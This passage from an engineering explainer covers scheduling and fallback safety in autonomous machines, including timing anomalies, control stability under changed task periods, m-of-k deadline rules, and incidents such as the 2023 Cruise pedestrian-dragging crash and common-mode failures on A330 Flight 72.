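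If the sensor task overruns, the executor can detect the overrun and stop the task. This protects later tasks but doesn't produce a new reading, so the braking task also needs to check the reading's age and respond safely if the data is old.

Larger estimates reduce this risk, but they can make a workable system look impossible. If engineers doubled every execution time estimate in the example, the longest chain would take an estimated 120 ms, so no schedule based on those estimates could meet the 70 ms deadline. Xu, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Safety-Aware Implementation of Control Tasks via Scheduling with Period Boosting and Compressing* that car software and processors have become so complex that estimates are rarely both safe and close to the real maximum.

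Repair can also fail when the validator's model of the machine is wrong. Suppose the model is set to a braking rate of 1 m/s² for a cart on a rail, but a heavy load reduces this to 0.5 m/s². When the cart is at 8 metres and moving at 2 m/s, the validator calculates that it will stop exactly at the 10-metre mark. The loaded cart needs 4 metres to stop, so it ends up at 12. Designers can set the model for the heaviest permitted load, which slows down an empty cart unnecessarily, or add a load sensor, which can itself fail.

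Engineers also can't model every situation in advance. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reported that Waymo's cars kept meeting new situations they had no script for. The company was deploying the cars in 15 US cities and adding more.

### When finishing early makes everything late

A system can finish later because one of its tasks finishes sooner, if the executor starts tasks dynamically, meaning that each processor takes the next available task as soon as it is free. Ronald Graham described such *timing anomalies* in 1966.

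The following example has four tasks on two processors, and no task can be interrupted.

| Task | Processor | WCET (ms) | Can start when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | immediately |
| B | 2 | 5 | A has ended |
| C | 2 | 3 | its camera image arrives at 3 ms |
| D | 1 | 6 | C has ended |

If every task takes its worst-case execution time, processor 2 starts C at 3 ms, because B isn't ready yet. D can then start at 6 ms, and all the tasks finish by 12 ms. But if A takes only 2 ms, B is ready before the camera image arrives. Processor 2 starts B immediately, and C has to wait until 7 ms.

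| Case | A (ms) | B (ms) | C (ms) | D (ms) | All tasks done (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task takes its WCET | 0–4 | 6–11 | 3–6 | 6–12 | 12 |
| A ends early, dynamic starts | 0–2 | 2–7 | 7–10 | 10–16 | 16 |
| A ends early, fixed start times | 0–2 | 6–11 | 3–6 | 6–12 | 12 |

Because A ends 2 ms early, the whole system finishes 4 ms late. A validator that tested only the case with maximum times would have accepted a deadline of 12 ms.

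Fixed start times prevent this because a task that ends early doesn't change when any other task starts. Each task's data is ready and its processor is free by its start time even if every task takes its WCET, so both are also true if some tasks end sooner. However, the system can't use the time saved when tasks end early.

A less strict remedy is to fix only each task's processor and the order of the tasks on it. Each task then starts at

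s(v) = max(r(v), f(p), f(u₁), f(u₂), …),

where r(v) is its release time, p is the previous task on its processor, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the tasks whose data it needs. If any of these end times becomes earlier, the maximum can't become later. In the example, processor 2 would wait for C even though B is ready. If C then ended at 5 ms instead of 6, D could start 1 ms early.

In *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) extended this idea to computers with several kinds of processor. Their method fixes the order in which tasks start and the type of processor each task uses, but a task can run on any free processor of that type, since all are equally fast. They prove that no run can then take longer than the one in which every task takes its WCET, so a single offline simulation of that run gives a safe upper bound.

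Without the method, that simulation can underestimate the finishing time. One example with seven tasks finishes after 18 time units if every task takes its worst-case execution time (WCET), but after 20.5 in a run where some tasks are faster. Simulating the slowest processor of each kind gives 20, which is still too low. In a second example, with ten tasks, the simulation gives 119 time units, but the longest of 10,000 runs with varying task times took 139. With the method, the maximum is again 119, or 116 if a heuristic chooses the order and the processor types.

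How often anomalies occur depends on the scheduling rule and the task graph. The researchers generated random systems, simulated each one 10,000 times, and counted the systems with at least one anomaly. With 20 loosely connected tasks and a rule that starts tasks in the order they become ready, 44.8% of systems had an anomaly. With many connections between tasks, the share was 0.2%, probably because fewer tasks can run in parallel. A rule that favours tasks near the start of the graph produced anomalies in at most 2.6% of systems. These figures are minimums because some systems may have anomalies that didn't occur in the simulated runs.

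In systems with anomalies, the method's guaranteed maximum finishing time was on average 5% to 25% lower than the longest time observed without it. Across all systems, the average finishing time rose by 4.2%, which is worthwhile when deadlines are hard. However, most simulated tasks had a longest running time 10 to 30 times their shortest, so anomalies may be less common in systems with steadier tasks. The model also omits message times, so a car's network would need further analysis.

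Alshaer and colleagues' temporal recovery method for repairing schedules may replace a schedule that is still valid with a longer one after a task finishes early. The validator can avoid this by comparing the two schedules and keeping the old one if it is better.

### Valid schedules that control the machine badly

A schedule can meet every deadline and still make a machine unsafe. Suppose a controller measures a cart's distance from a target every 0.1 seconds and moves the cart towards it at a speed of 12 times that distance per second. If the cart starts at distance e and keeps this speed for P seconds, its new distance is

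(1 − 12P) · e.

With P = 0.1, the factor is −0.2. A cart that starts 10 cm away overshoots by 2 cm, comes back to within 0.4 cm and soon settles.

After a processor fails, the repaired schedule runs the controller only every 0.2 seconds. The controller meets every new deadline, but each run now multiplies the position error by −1.4. The distance from the target grows from 10 cm to 14, 20 and 27 cm, on alternating sides.

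Engineers could lower the controller's speed factor from 12 to 6 for this schedule. The cart would then settle again but take twice as long. Xu and colleagues point out that redesigning a controller for each schedule isn't always realistic, especially if different teams design the controller and the software. To make such a repair, a validator would need a list of the periods at which each controller works safely.

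Some missed deadlines do no harm. If the controller misses an update, the cart continues with its previous command. At the target, that command is zero speed, so nothing changes. But if the controller misses the update after its first command, 10 cm from the target, the cart overshoots by 14 cm. If it misses two in a row, the cart overshoots by 26 cm. If there is a wall 20 cm beyond the target, the cart hits it after two misses at that moment but not after one.

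A rule against two consecutive misses is still not enough, because the controller can miss every second update. Each command then lasts 0.2 seconds, and the cart swings further and further from the target, as it does with the longer period. A rule that at least two of any three consecutive updates must be on time works here. Under this rule, a cart that starts 10 cm from the target never gets more than 14 cm away, and the swings die out.

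Xu and colleagues allow some missed deadlines so that one processor can run more controllers than it could if every deadline had to be met. They call a controller safe if the machine stays within a set distance of the path it would follow if no deadlines were missed. For each controller, their program looks for rules of the form "at least m of any k consecutive runs must be on time" that keep it safe. The number of possible patterns of misses grows exponentially with time, so the program calculates an upper limit on how far the machine can deviate instead of testing every pattern. It then searches for a timetable that satisfies a safe rule for every controller.

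The timetable divides time into equal slots, and each controller runs in only some of them. In one example, running all five controllers takes up to 60 ms, but a 28 ms slot is long enough for any two. Shorter slots let controllers react sooner but leave more of them waiting, so the program tries several slot lengths.

A runtime validator could enforce the resulting rule by recording each controller's last few hits and misses. But the safety argument covers only linear models of machines over a limited time. It also compares the machine with its intended path, so it doesn't help if that path leads into an obstacle.

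### Machines that make no progress

A machine can fail to make progress even when each repair is valid. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both routes are about 10 metres long. Small measurement errors change which route looks shorter. If the repair program always chooses the one that looks shorter, the robot keeps turning from one side to the other until it has to stop in front of the obstacle.

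The robot can avoid this by keeping its current route unless the other is shorter by some margin, such as half a metre. A larger margin makes switching rarer but keeps the robot on a poor route for longer. The robot must still leave its current route immediately if it becomes unsafe, so the margin doesn't help when both routes keep becoming unsafe. A scheduler that alternates between two timetables needs a similar margin, especially since each changeover carries risks.

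The machine may also stop and not start again. Zhong's robot, for example, could back out of a dead end and return to it if its planner proposed the same movement again, so the system requests more varied proposals from the planner.

Collision rates alone can hide this problem. When the researchers chose randomly among the movements their shield allowed, 7% of runs had a collision, compared with 9% for a learned ranking without a shield. But the random version completed only 31% of tasks and got stuck in 22% of runs, while the learned ranking completed 59% and got stuck in 10%.

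Stopping a machine may not keep it safe. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some lost battery power and had to be towed. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that the stalled cars blocked traffic.

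A validator that treats standing still as permanently safe should also check the car's remaining charge, so that the car could leave the area or ask for help while it still has enough to move. But heavy traffic can also delay a tow truck.

### When the fallback does harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, which was one of its standard responses to a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

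*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from the external investigation that Cruise commissioned. Times are relative to the taxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | the other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | she enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | the taxi's computer sends braking and steering commands |
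| 0 | the taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | the taxi stops |
| 1.83 | it starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| within 5 | remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 | a slipping wheel makes the software slow the taxi down |
| 8.8 | the taxi comes to its final stop |

The taxi's two possible fallbacks were to pull over or to stay where it was. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the software mistook the impact for a side collision and therefore chose to pull over.

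The laser sensors had a blind spot close to the vehicle. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person. The investigators found no ordinary hardware or software fault, since the system worked as designed but its design didn't cover this situation.

The software wrongly treated the taxi's position as part of the recoverable set, as if the taxi could safely pull over from there. The industry calls the intended end state of pulling over a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

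Cruise changed the software so that the taxi would have stayed still in this situation. Koopman argues that after such a collision, the taxi should at least have needed remote staff's approval to move again. The remote staff connected too late to prevent the second movement because the taxi had waited only a twentieth of a second.

Staying still can also be the wrong choice. On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo car got stranded on trolley tracks in San Diego. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks* describes how the car reversed through the lowered barrier to clear the tracks. No train is reported to have hit it. A rule to wait for a human would have kept this car on the tracks. A fallback after a collision therefore has to account for what may be under the car and where the car is standing, and sometimes no safe option is left.

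Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 vehicles. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the expected number of such collisions would range from about one every two years to almost five a year. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the regulator's investigation, noted that Cruise had since gone out of business and that none of its driverless systems were still on public roads.

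### One fault that disables several protections

A backup adds much less safety if it can fail for the same reason as the main system. Suppose two computers each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both happen in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if the computers share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 hours, they fail together about a thousand times as often.

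A shared design, like shared power, can make redundant parts fail together. Each of the A330's three primary flight computers had two channels that checked each other's calculations. Different teams wrote the software for the channels, but from the same specification, so both channels calculated a pitch-down on Flight 72. They read the sensor data at slightly different moments, and their results differed enough for the system to transfer control to other computers.

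The transfer didn't solve the problem, because the other primary computers used the same method and received the same false data. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, the second computer commanded another, smaller one. The system switched to a simpler mode without the stall protection only after this second pitch-down. The extra computers protected the aircraft if one broke, but they all shared the same gap in their specification.

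A fault can also affect a whole fleet. On the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless Apollo Go taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reported that some passengers remained inside for up to 90 minutes because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step into heavy traffic. The cause was still unclear more than a week later, but so many simultaneous stops suggest a shared fault. Stopping may be a reasonable fallback for one car, but a hundred stopped cars can block roads and need more help than the operator can send at once.

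Operators can reduce the risk of such failures by updating a few vehicles at a time and by ensuring that each vehicle can reach a safe place without a network connection. Neither measure helps against a fault that is already in every vehicle and appears only under rare conditions.

The same problem can occur inside a single car. Suppose one computer runs the planner and the validator and stores the reference schedules. If it fails, the other computers would continue with the old schedule, which still assigns work to the failed computer, and nothing would be left to replace that schedule. Engineers can store a suitable reference schedule on every computer, with a rule for switching to it when messages from the failed computer stop arriving. But as in the self-healing networks, some computers might switch while others don't, so they have to agree on the switch first, which takes time and requires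 a working network.
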